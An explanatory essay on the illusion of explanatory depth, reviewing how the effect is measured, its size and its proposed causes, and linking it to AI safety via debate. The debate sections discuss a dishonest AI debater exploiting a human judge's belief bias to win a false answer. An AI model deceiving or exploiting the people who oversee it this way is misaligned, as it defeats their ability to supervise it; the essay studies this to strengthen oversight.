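# The illusion of explanatory depth and asking people to explain mechanisms

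## What the illusion is and how it bears on AI debate

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate their ability to explain how something works. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, as Waytz recounts in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2017). People show it for household devices, natural phenomena such as snow and earthquakes, and government policies.

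Suppose someone who has used zippers all their life is sure they know how one works. A friend asks them to explain it step by step, from the hand on the tab to the two strips of cloth holding together. They say that the slider pushes the teeth together and the teeth lock. The friend asks why the teeth lock when they went together so easily, and the person can't answer. If they had rated their understanding before the conversation and rated it again now, the second rating might well be lower. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard laboratory procedure using the same example, in which people rate their knowledge of the zipper, try to explain it, and rate their knowledge again.

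Each tooth on a zip has a small bump on one face and a hollow on the other, and the two rows are offset by half a tooth. Inside the slider is a Y-shaped channel. As the slider moves up, the arms of the Y bend the two strips toward each other. This fans the teeth out slightly, so a tooth from one side can enter the gap between two teeth on the other. Behind the slider, the strips straighten and the gaps close, trapping each bump in the hollow of the next tooth. When the slider moves down, a wedge at the fork of the Y forces the rows apart again.

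The illusion is narrower than overconfidence in general. It does not seem to affect some kinds of knowledge, such as knowledge of the world's capital cities, and Meyers and colleagues treat those exceptions as what sets it apart.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation is a causal account that shows how each step brings about the next. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil required participants to write down a causal chain that connected the steps. Philosophers of science use a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a minimal definition as broadly adopted, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The account of the zipper is a mechanistic explanation because it names the parts and what each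 does to the next. Writing only "the teeth lock" would not be enough, since the locking is what needs explaining.

People can easily mistake knowing what a thing is for, or how to operate it, for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Ordinary language blurs the two. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the signal. So a person who says they understand how a speaker works may truthfully mean that they know how to use it.

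Functional explanations are good explanations, and a functional and a mechanistic explanation can both be true of the same thing. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, use the example of a poisonous mushroom. One can explain its toxin mechanistically, as the product of a particular metabolic process, or functionally, as an adaptation that deters animals from eating the mushroom. A person with only the functional explanation knows something real about the mushroom but could not describe how it makes the poison.

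A person can also know that one thing causes another without knowing how. *Levels and kinds of explanation* gives the standard example of smoking and cancer. Knowing that smoking causes cancer is enough to advise someone not to smoke, but a mechanistic explanation must also describe how substances in the smoke damage genetic material.

Listing reasons is different again, because it means saying why one holds a view. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, point out that a reason can appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling. One of the policies in their study was cap and trade, under which a government limits total carbon emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits to emit. "I support it because we owe our grandchildren a stable climate" may be an excellent reason, but it contains no mechanism. A mechanistic explanation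 would be that the limit makes permits scarce, scarcity gives them a price, and the price leads firms that can cut emissions cheaply to do so and sell the permits they no longer need. Someone can readily give reasons for supporting the policy without being able to explain how it works.

A mechanism request is a request for a mechanistic explanation of a thing or a claim. "Why do you think so?" is usually a request for reasons, and we shouldn't expect the two kinds of request to have the same effect.

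### Three quantities that can move separately

Studies in this area measure at least three things, and much confusion comes from mistaking a change in one for a change in another.

Rated understanding is a person's own score for how well they understand how something works. The scale usually goes from 1 to 7. Meyers and colleagues used 1 for very little understanding and 7 for very thorough understanding. The score doesn't directly bear on whether any particular claim is true.

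Confidence in an answer is the probability a person gives to it being true. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) stated these probabilities, so they could express low confidence when a debate had not helped them.

Position extremity is how far a person's rating of a policy lies from the neutral midpoint of the scale. Fernbach and colleagues had people rate policies from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), so a rating *r* has an extremity of |*r* − 4|, which runs from 0 for a neutral person to 3 for someone at either end. The measure ignores direction, so a person who moves from 7 to 1 has an extremity of 3 both times. The researchers also asked people how certain they were of their positions, on a separate five-point scale. That certainty is closer to confidence in an answer, but it is about a person's own stance, so there is no agreed fact to check it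 against.

One of these can fall without the others falling. Someone who discovers that they cannot explain how aspirin brings down a fever may drop their rated understanding from 5 to 2 but remain 99 per cent sure that it does, because they have taken it and it worked. Conversely, a new forecast can cut a person's confidence that it will rain tomorrow from 90 per cent to 30 per cent without changing how well they think they understand rain. A voter who finds that they cannot explain cap and trade may still oppose it just as firmly on principle. Any claim that these quantities move together is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

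### AI debate

The illusion is relevant to AI safety because of debate, a method of overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even grade answers to, without help. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction to favour, for example, whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning each system gains exactly what the other loses, and training consists of playing it many times.

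"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. After each statement, the judge might think the question is settled, but the other debater has an incentive to bring up a fact that reopens it.

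Irving and colleagues' whole proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An example from arithmetic shows why one might believe this. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge cannot count them all. But the debater must also say how many are in each half of the range, and since the total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. The honest debater points to a wrong figure, the dishonest debater has to split that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they are arguing over a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime. This takes about ten rounds, and doubling the range adds one more.

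There is a general result behind the example. Let *H* be a judge who can do only fast computation (technically, computation in polynomial time). Alone, *H* can settle a question *q* only if it is easy. With two debaters making statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the first debater can force a win when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

which reads: there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that leaves the judge convinced. Under perfect play, and with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class to be far larger than what *H* could handle alone. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy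 only. A human being is not a polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee of correctness, and the single experiment in their paper used an image classifier as the judge.

In their version nobody has to lie, since both debaters may choose the same answer. Researchers testing the method usually assign the sides, so that an honest debater argues for the true answer and a dishonest debater argues for the false one.

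### The judge as the weak point

The primes example depends on the last step, where the judge checks one number and gets it right. Many questions have no such step, so the exchange ends with two statements about the world and the judge has to choose the one that seems more believable.

Irving and Askell made this the centre of their case for experiments on people in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They see debate as amplifying the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who gives up a bias once it is exposed could reach better verdicts through debate than they could alone. But if judges accept whatever confirms their existing views, they would reward debaters for supplying it, and training would produce debaters skilled at doing so. Irving and Askell suggested that debate may work only above some threshold of judging ability, but they called this only an intuition and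 said nobody knew whether people are above it. Because language models in 2019 were too weak to hold a real debate, they proposed using people as debaters as well as judges.

In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who decided in favor of the dishonest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, not knowing what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

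The most important difficulty here, and the first worry Irving and colleagues list, is that a debater may open with a false statement that the judge already believes. People are prone to belief bias, which means they tend to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think rather than by whether it is valid. A debate also follows only one line of argument, and the honest debater's line may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

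When a car with its windows shut pulls away from a traffic light, a helium balloon floating inside on a string swings forward. The air in the car is denser than the balloon, so the air lags and presses toward the rear, and the higher pressure there pushes the balloon to the front. People may expect the balloon to swing backward because most things in an accelerating car seem to lurch that way. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* mentions earlier experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in which people debated questions much like this one, drawn largely from a book of simple but counterintuitive physics problems.

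An example with invented numbers illustrates the handicap. The judge begins at 80 per cent for "backward", which is odds of 4 to 1 against the truth. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply those odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if the true answer were right than if the false one were. An argument with a factor of 4 brings the judge only to even odds. An argument with a factor of 6 should win, since it takes the judge to 60 per cent for "forward". But belief bias may add a second handicap. If it leads the judge to treat that factor of 6 as a factor of 3, the judge finishes at about 43 per cent for "forward" and the dishonest debater wins.

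The judge's starting point is reasonable, because most claims that sound wrong are wrong, and a judge without that instinct would be easy to fool. But the instinct misleads on some questions, and the judge cannot tell by introspection which ones.

Irving and colleagues expected that strong debaters would learn to influence belief bias directly. They thought this would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. Asking the judge to explain a mechanism may be one way to reduce it. The judge who favours "backward" probably feels that they understand why the balloon would move that way. If the honest debater asks them to explain, step by step, what pushes it backward, the judge may become less confident in the false answer.

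For that to work, trying to explain would have to lower the judge's rating of their own understanding, and that lower rating would then have to reduce their confidence in the answer, which is a separate measure. The request would also have to help the honest debater more than the dishonest one. The dishonest debater could ask the same judge to explain what could push the balloon forward, and most judges would find that even harder. No published experiment appears to have tried the request inside a debate, so the case for and against it has to come from research on people explaining zippers, snow and tax policy, and from debates in which nobody made the request.

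## How the illusion is measured and how large it is

The procedure of rating, explaining and rating again is a shortened form of the one Rozenblit and Keil used in 2002. Later researchers have kept some steps of the 2002 procedure and dropped others.

### The procedure, step by step

Participants first learned what the numbers on the 7-point scale meant. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes how they saw illustrated examples of how someone at level 1, 4 or 7 could explain the workings of a crossbow. Without such training, one person might rate their understanding of zippers a 6 because they use zippers every day, and another because they know as much about zippers as anyone they have met.

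Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that they later explained only four of these. Because the list was so long, they could hardly guess which items they would have to explain.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a toilet, which people may be surprised to find hard to explain. Suppose a participant rated their understanding of toilets at 5 and now has to write a mechanistic explanation of one. They write that the handle releases water from the tank, the water washes out the bowl, and the tank fills up again. Reading this over, they notice they haven't said why the bowl empties instead of overflowing, so they lower their rating to 4.

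Next, the participant gets a diagnostic question, which a person can answer correctly only if they understand the mechanism. For the toilet, the question might be why a bucket of water flushes the bowl when poured in quickly but not when poured in slowly. The participant doesn't know, and lowers their rating to 2.

They then read an expert's account. In the common siphon design, the pipe leaving the bowl bends upward and then down again. A fast rush of water fills the whole bend, and the water falling down the far side pulls the rest of the water out of the bowl until air gets in. A slow trickle only spills over the top of the bend, so no siphon forms. The participant rates how well they understood toilets before reading the account (still 2), then how well they understand them now (6).

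Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated this whole sequence with 83 students at Binghamton University, who explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. The diagnostic question for the pump was how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. Each student gave five ratings per device.

The drop across five ratings can be calculated in more than one way. Wilson compares the average rating before explaining with the average straight after. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz instead used the rating after the diagnostic question because, based on the 2002 work, they considered it the best reflection of what people thought they could explain. For the imaginary participant above, the first method gives a drop of one point and the second a drop of three. Only one of those three points comes from the attempt to explain. The other two come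 from the diagnostic question, whose writer had to know how a toilet works and where people's explanations of it tend to stop. A debater who asks a judge to explain something can hope for the one-point kind of drop without knowing much about the judge, but needs to know where the gap in the judge's understanding is to get the further drop.

The final rating, which people give after reading the expert's account, helps check why their earlier scores fell. If the experiment had merely made them feel modest, we'd expect their scores to stay low. People whose scores rise again are probably still using the scale to report how much they understand.

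### How big the drop is

*Understanding, fast and shallow* gives a standardised size for the drop, which other researchers had worked out from the means and standard deviations in the second and third of Rozenblit and Keil's studies. It is Cohen's *d* of 0.49, where

*d* = (mean rating before − mean rating after) / standard deviation of the ratings.

If the standard deviation were 1.4 points (an invented but plausible figure), a *d* of 0.49 would be a drop of about 0.7 points on the 7-point scale. An average rating of 5 would fall to about 4.3.

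If the ratings before and after both follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen "before" rating will be higher than a randomly chosen "after" rating from a different person about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The share of people who lower their own rating may well be greater than 64 per cent, since someone who starts high tends to stay fairly high. An experimenter comparing separate groups would need around 64 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. The drop is easy to see in an average over many people, but it is modest and doesn't allow a confident prediction about any one person. Most people still think they understand something after the procedure.

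The wording of the first question may account for part of this modest drop. When people are asked how well they understand a zipper, they may think of how to use it, as with the Bluetooth speaker in Zemla and Corral's example. After writing a causal explanation, they know the experimenter is interested in the teeth and the slider. They may then lower their score because they are answering a different question, not because their first answer was wrong.

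Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this by giving half their students the original instructions and telling the other half, from the start, to rate how well they understood the physical and mechanical workings of each device. The drop was considerably smaller with the clearer instructions (*d* = 0.60 for the difference between the groups). The illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. The combined analysis seems to have counted each student's two devices as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but the effect of the instructions was also statistically significant for each device separately. The results show that a large drop in an experiment with vague instructions shouldn't be read as pure self-deception, though two devices are too few to say how much of the illusion in general would remain with better wording.

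The drop would also be misleading if people knew more than they managed to write, since their first ratings might then be accurate and their later ones too low. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz examined this too. Before explaining a device, some students listed things that were similar to it but lacked some crucial feature, and spelled out the similarities and differences. The researchers hoped this would bring the causal structure to mind and improve the explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and the drop in ratings got larger (*d* = 0.45). So people don't seem to have much unwritten mechanical knowledge that a little prompting would bring out, or at least this sort of prompting didn't do so.

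Another rival explanation is regression to the mean. Any single rating contains some error, and a person who gives an unusually high rating has probably erred upward, so their next rating will tend to be closer to the average. Wilson discusses this as an alternative account of the illusion, and there is surely some regression in the data. But it has trouble explaining the main result, because regression lowers high ratings and raises low ones, which on its own leaves the average unchanged. Suppose three people rate their understanding of a helicopter at 7, 4 and 1, and the extreme scores are partly flukes. Their second ratings might be 6, 4 and 2, which still average 4. For regression alone to lower the average, an experimenter would have to select the items or people with high first ratings and follow only those. Regression could easily explain which people's ratings fall furthest, though,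 so we should be careful with any claim that the most confident people have the largest illusions.

Wilson also brought people back after a week to repeat the procedure. Some of the original drop had lasted, with ratings still lower than at the outset both for devices people had explained the week before and for devices that were new to them. When they wrote explanations again, their ratings fell by more than they had in the first session. Failing to explain something evidently has some lasting effect, but it doesn't eliminate the illusion.

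Researchers have since found the drop for topics other than household devices, including political policies, historical and economic issues, and mental health disorders, according to Wilson. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) had 102 university students answer four general questions, such as how zippers work. One group questioned a customised version of ChatGPT, which replied with explanations the researchers had prepared. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group read nothing. All the students then rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

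Ratings fell overall, and they fell most among the students who had questioned ChatGPT. Their ratings fell about 0.9 points more than the control group's and about 0.5 points more than those of students who had read the same text. The 0.5-point difference is only a little over twice its standard error, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the readers did. The design differs from the 2002 one because students compared the explanation they expected to write with the one they then wrote, rather than rating their understanding of zippers. Still, students in the chatbot group overrated how well they could explain the mechanism even though they had just had a good explanation in front of them.

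### Devices against capitals, recipes and films

People may overrate themselves at nearly everything and lower their ratings a little whenever they have to perform. If so, the study of zippers found ordinary overconfidence, not a special illusion about explanations.

To test whether general overconfidence explained the drop in ratings, Rozenblit and Keil made the same before-and-after comparison for other kinds of knowledge. They asked about facts, such as the names of capital cities; procedures, such as how to cook pasta or make an international phone call; and narratives (the plots of films). If general overconfidence were responsible, these ratings should have fallen about as far as the ratings for devices, but they did not. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz summarise the results as showing no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and narratives. The drop was large only where people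 had to give a causal account, as they did for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows.

The comparison is good evidence that something about explanation matters, because it holds a great deal constant. A person who wants to impress the experimenter has as much reason to exaggerate their knowledge of films as of can openers. Someone who becomes more modest when questioned should become more modest about pasta too.

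But people whose ratings don't drop may still have overrated their knowledge. Someone who is sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney will rate their knowledge highly, write "Sydney", and rate their knowledge just as highly again. Writing the answer can't alert them to the mistake, so they will find out only when somebody tells them that the capital is Canberra. When people try to explain a mechanism, however, they can often notice for themselves that a step is missing. So a comparison that stops before people see the correct answers measures both how far they overrate their knowledge and how easily they can detect this by trying to use it. Rozenblit and Keil thought that explanations are unusually hard to check in advance, and proposed this as one cause of the illusion.

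Children show a similar contrast. In a 2004 study of kindergartners, second-graders and fourth-graders, Candice Mills and Frank Keil found that the two older groups clearly lowered their ratings for mechanical devices after trying to explain them, but the children did not do this for procedures. By about age seven or eight, then, children already overestimate how well they understand devices, and can discover this by trying to explain how one works.

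Meyers (2024), in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six preregistered experiments. In one, people showed the illusion for the plots of films they knew well, contrary to the 2002 result. In another, they did not show it for common procedures, consistent with the 2002 result. It isn't obvious why the result for films was different this time. A plot is partly a causal chain, since one event usually leads to the next, so perhaps it was never a very clean example of non-causal knowledge.

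The last of Meyers's six experiments raises a more serious problem for the measure. Meyers took a design that had produced the illusion in earlier experiments, added common procedures to the items, and found no illusion. If people overrated their understanding of zippers by a fixed amount, adding questions about familiar procedures shouldn't eliminate the effect. People may rate each item partly by comparison with the others, or being able to do one thing well may keep up their confidence about the rest. In either case, the size of the drop depends on the test as well as the person taking it, so the *d* of 0.49 shouldn't be treated as a constant of human psychology.

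### Whether people's explanations are any good

The evidence so far consists of people's ratings of their own understanding. If someone's rating drops from 5 to 3, they have changed their mind about how well they understand, but we can't know which rating was more accurate without testing what they can do.

In a 2006 experiment at the University of Liverpool, 81 volunteers took such a test on bicycles. They were psychology students, prospective students and parents, and most rarely or never cycled. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7. Then they had to complete a sketch of a bicycle by drawing the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. After that, they chose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, and rated their knowledge again.

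The scoring counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle, and 44 per cent of the volunteers made at least one in their drawing. The most common mistakes involved the chain, which 36 per cent got wrong, mostly by running it around both wheels. A real chain runs only from the pedals to the back wheel. If it also went around the front wheel, it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. Other volunteers joined the frame to both wheels in a way that made steering impossible.

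Forty per cent also chose at least one wrong picture, so poor drawing was not the main problem. Nor was a failure to think about function, because 60 per cent of a further 94 people from the same population still made a drawing error after a heavy hint to consider what the pedals and chain do and how one steers. The hint probably did not make performance worse, since this group included more women, who made about three times as many errors as men in these two experiments. Only 9 per cent of 68 keen cyclists made a drawing error, as did 16 per cent of 58 more non-experts who had a real bicycle in front of them. The task was therefore fair, and anyone can get the information by looking. People had seen bicycles all their lives, and almost all of them had learned to ride one, without memorising where the chain goes.

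In the first group, people's average rating of their understanding went from 4.6 before the drawing task to 4.5 after it. In the group that had the hint, it went from 4.2 to 4.0. Neither drop was statistically significant. About half of these people had just designed a bicycle that wouldn't work properly, yet on average they hardly changed their opinion of how well they understood bicycles. The keen cyclists, who mostly did well, went up slightly, from 5.4 to 5.6.

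The most likely reason is that nobody told them they were wrong. A person who draws the chain around both wheels still has a complete drawing that looks roughly like a bicycle, with no blank space to show the mistake. Some did notice a problem, and one commented afterwards that they hadn't thought for long enough about the front wheel turning. Writing a step-by-step causal account may make gaps easier to see than drawing does, which would help to explain why Rozenblit and Keil found larger drops. But a written account can also be complete and wrong. For example, a judge may believe that a helium balloon in an accelerating car swings backward. If asked for a mechanism, they may reply that everything loose in a car gets thrown backward when it speeds up, and that the balloon is loose. That answer has no visible gap, so a judge who is satisfied with it has no reason to lower their rating.

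People who rated their knowledge higher before the task tended to make fewer errors, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.43 across the three groups. (A correlation of −0.43 means that ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in errors.) After trying to show how a bicycle works, people were no better overall at judging how they compared with others. The correlation between ratings and errors became stronger in the first group, from −0.43 to −0.48, and weaker in the other two, from −0.36 to −0.32 and from −0.35 to −0.29.

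Researchers can also score the written explanations and check whether ratings fall furthest for the people who give the weakest ones. Wilson reports earlier work from the same laboratory in which how complete an explanation seemed and how many causal links it contained predicted the size of the drop. Meyers used ChatGPT to score the quality of people's explanations and compared each score with how well the person had thought they understood the item. The larger this gap was, the further the person's rating tended to fall, as we would expect if people were correcting a real mistake about their own understanding.

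However, Meyers found this relationship only for the items that people had explained. Ratings also fell for items they had not explained, but the size of that fall had no such relationship with the quality of their explanations. Some of the drop in a typical experiment may therefore be a general loss of confidence that has little to do with any gap the person has found in their knowledge. If a rating falls from 6 to 3, an experimenter who hasn't scored the explanation can't tell whether the person discovered that they don't know how a zipper works, or explained it rather well and became less sure of themselves.

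## Why people overrate their understanding

A person takes only a few seconds to rate how well they understand a zipper. That is too little time to build an explanation and check it, so they have to rely on a quicker cue, such as how familiar zippers are. These cues can be badly misleading. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless", but the people who watched it still became more confident that they could land a plane safely themselves.

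Most proposed causes of the illusion are cues that people may use when they first rate their understanding. Several could affect the same person at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against another.

### Large parts, visible parts and explanations with no end

Rozenblit and Keil proposed that people mistake a grasp of a system's large parts for a grasp of its small ones. Someone may know that a refrigerator has a pump that drives a fluid around a loop, picking up heat inside the cabinet and releasing it at the back. This account is correct and probably feels like understanding, but it doesn't explain why the fluid picks up heat in one place and releases it in another. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure section, where it boils and takes in heat. The pump then compresses the vapour, which makes it hot enough to condense and give up its heat to the room.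 A person who knows the first account may assume they could also give the second.

If a rough outline of how something works is enough to make people overrate their understanding, the illusion should be larger for things that have parts within parts. That fits the finding that ratings fell much further for devices than for capital cities, whose names have no mechanism to explain. The idea is less good at predicting who will overrate what. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. If the idea were right, they should overestimate their ability to explain Wi-Fi too.

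People may also mistake what they can see in an object for what they remember about it. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals turn the back wheel, so they may never notice that they couldn't do it without the bicycle in front of them. Memory for familiar objects is often poor. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which fewer than half the participants could pick out the correct drawing of a US penny from a set of fifteen.

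In their last two experiments, Studies 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil looked for the sources of people's confidence. People's initial ratings of their understanding were higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. The correlation was strong, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is strongest where the mechanism is in view. But devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts. A can opener is easier to understand than a television, so some of the extra confidence may be deserved.

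Rozenblit and Keil also propose that people cannot easily test their own understanding, because an explanation has no fixed end. Someone can check whether they know how to cook pasta by running through the steps until the pasta is ready. But an explanation of how a refrigerator works could stop at the pump, the boiling fluid or the forces between molecules, so it is hard to know when it is finished. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) point out in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* that people seldom explain how things work. People therefore get little practice at judging whether they can.

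Carelessness seems to be part of the reason people overrate their understanding, but even people with good reason to check it do so badly. Rozenblit and Keil warned participants in advance that they would have to show what they knew. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* quotes their finding that the warning made the drop in self-ratings smaller but did not remove it.

### Abstract thinking

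Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla suggested in 2010 that people overrate their understanding because they think about objects abstractly. A person can think of a pen abstractly, as a thing for writing, or concretely, as a ball, a tube of ink and a spring. Meyers and colleagues explain that an abstract view has less detail, so it is likely to hide the gaps in a person's knowledge. If so, getting people to think concretely should lower their initial ratings of their understanding, which would shrink the illusion.

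In one of the 2010 experiments, participants first answered questions about either why or how they do ordinary things, such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. The "why" questions were meant to make them think abstractly, and the "how" questions concretely. The type of question changed the size of the illusion, but Zemla and Corral report that it had no effect on the first ratings. This is a problem for the theory that abstract thinking inflates the first rating. If the first ratings were the same, the difference must have come from the ratings people gave after explaining.

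Körner and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. Earlier research had linked having power over others with abstract thinking, so they expected powerful people to show a larger illusion. In the first of their three preregistered studies, 163 people, nearly all of them students, imagined either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. The participants then rated their understanding of either devices or procedures and explained them. Across all three studies, which included 607 people, power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

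Körner and colleagues also examined the earlier findings on abstract thinking with meta-analytic methods and judged their evidential value to be weak. There is not much evidence for the idea, but their own studies don't refute it either, because imagining oneself as a landlord is a roundabout way to change how abstractly one thinks about a zipper.

### Mistaking what a thing does for how it works

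In 2010, Alter and his co-authors also found a smaller illusion when they asked people how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how a ballpoint pen works. This finding may have a simpler explanation. Mentioning the parts makes it clear that the question is about the mechanism. With the usual wording, people may answer the easier question of what a pen does.

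Silk-Eglit and Kurtz took their results with clearer instructions as evidence that confusing function with mechanism causes much of the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil had also considered this possibility, and saw that natural phenomena offer a test. Earthquakes and tides have no function, so people can't mistake it for the mechanism. If this confusion were the only cause, people's ratings of their understanding of earthquakes should not fall. The ratings did fall, though perhaps by less than those for devices (*p* < .07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion was a small factor.

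Zemla and Corral tested it more directly in 2024, in two experiments that didn't ask anyone for an explanation. In the first, 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood 41 devices on a 7-point scale. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and the other half saw its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. Ratings averaged 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, a gap at least as large as the drop in ratings people typically show after writing an explanation. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and the exception, a spray bottle, showed almost no difference.

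This seems to conflict with the 2002 finding that devices with more visible parts get higher ratings. But Zemla and Corral compared ratings of the same device, so differences in complexity can't explain their result. Familiar parts may also make people more confident, and unfamiliar ones less confident. Bicycle riders have seen the chain many times, but few people have looked inside a sewing machine.

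Unfamiliar parts in the picture also create a problem for the experiment. A student who had been thinking about mechanisms all along might see an engine full of parts they cannot name, realize they know less than they thought, and rightly lower their rating. The picture would then have lowered the rating without changing how the student understood the question.

The second experiment therefore had no pictures. It involved 381 undergraduates and the same 41 devices. With each device, one group judged a true-or-false statement about a function, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another group judged statements about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A third group only rated the devices. None of the statements concerned any of the 41 devices, and participants were not told whether their answers were right. Average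 ratings were 4.84 in the mechanism group, 5.10 in the function group and 5.11 in the group that saw no statements.

Irrelevant questions about scars changed how well people thought they understood staplers by only a quarter of a point, but any effect is notable. The function group's ratings nearly matched those of the group that saw no statements, as we'd expect if people think about function by default.

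The mechanism statements were also harder, so they may simply have made students feel less competent. Zemla and Corral acknowledge this and suggest testing it by giving people difficult maths problems instead. Their one piece of evidence against it is that ratings tended to fall most for the same devices in the first and second experiments, which a general loss of confidence would not obviously cause. But the correlation was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation among devices.

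Their theory also predicts that if a person knows an object's mechanism better than its function, thinking about mechanisms should raise the person's rating. They didn't test this. Such objects are rare, but Zemla and Corral give the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose exact purpose is unknown even though archaeologists have studied its parts in detail.

These experiments show that a picture or a few unrelated questions can lower people's ratings even when they don't try to explain anything. But the experiments don't show that the illusion is only a reasonable misreading of a vague question, because participants in the 2002 procedure had already seen, in the crossbow examples, what counted as understanding. If they still based their ratings on function, they were misjudging their own knowledge.

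### Other people's knowledge

Most people who say they understand how vaccines work are relying on other people's understanding. Nathaniel Rabb, Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman argued in 2019 that people depend on a community of knowledge and don't keep good track of which parts they know themselves. If they are right, people should rate their own understanding of something higher when they hear that others understand it, even if they learn nothing about it.

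Zemla and Corral cite evidence that people rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after hearing that scientists understand it than after hearing that scientists don't. In Sloman and Rabb's 2016 experiments, the effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. So people seem to count others' knowledge as their own only when they could get access to it.

Search engines make a great deal of knowledge available. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on how using them affects people's ratings of their own knowledge. Some participants searched online for explanations, such as how a zipper works. They then rated how well they could explain unrelated things they hadn't looked up, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. They gave themselves higher ratings than people who had not searched.

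This result could have more mundane explanations. The searchers may have spent longer on the task, read more, or become more confident about everything. They might also have thought they were being asked how well they could explain something with the internet's help. The study's abstract, quoted in Information Literacy (2015), lists an experiment that counts against each of these explanations. For example, searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the later questions, which is hard to explain if they were counting on looking things up. Information Literacy also reports that the effect occurred even when people's searches found nothing.

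In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the content can't account for the difference.

Searching the internet can't be the original cause of the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil found it in 2002, before most people could look things up wherever they were. Searching also raises people's ratings of how well they understand topics they haven't searched for, so it may increase their confidence generally, in addition to any mistakes they make about a particular object, such as a zipper.

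### What people feel they ought to know

Christian Gaviria and Javier Corredor proposed in 2021 that people overrate their understanding more when they feel they should understand the topic. Meyers and colleagues report that, in Gaviria and Corredor's studies, people overestimated their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market, and thought it more socially desirable to know about inflation. The link between desirability and overestimation held after Gaviria and Corredor controlled for people's familiarity with the topics.

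*Understanding, fast and shallow* again tested the link between social desirability and the illusion, and also tested whether people use desirability as a quick, intuitive cue. If they do, they should rely on it more when they have little time or attention to spare, so an additional mental burden during the first rating should strengthen the link.

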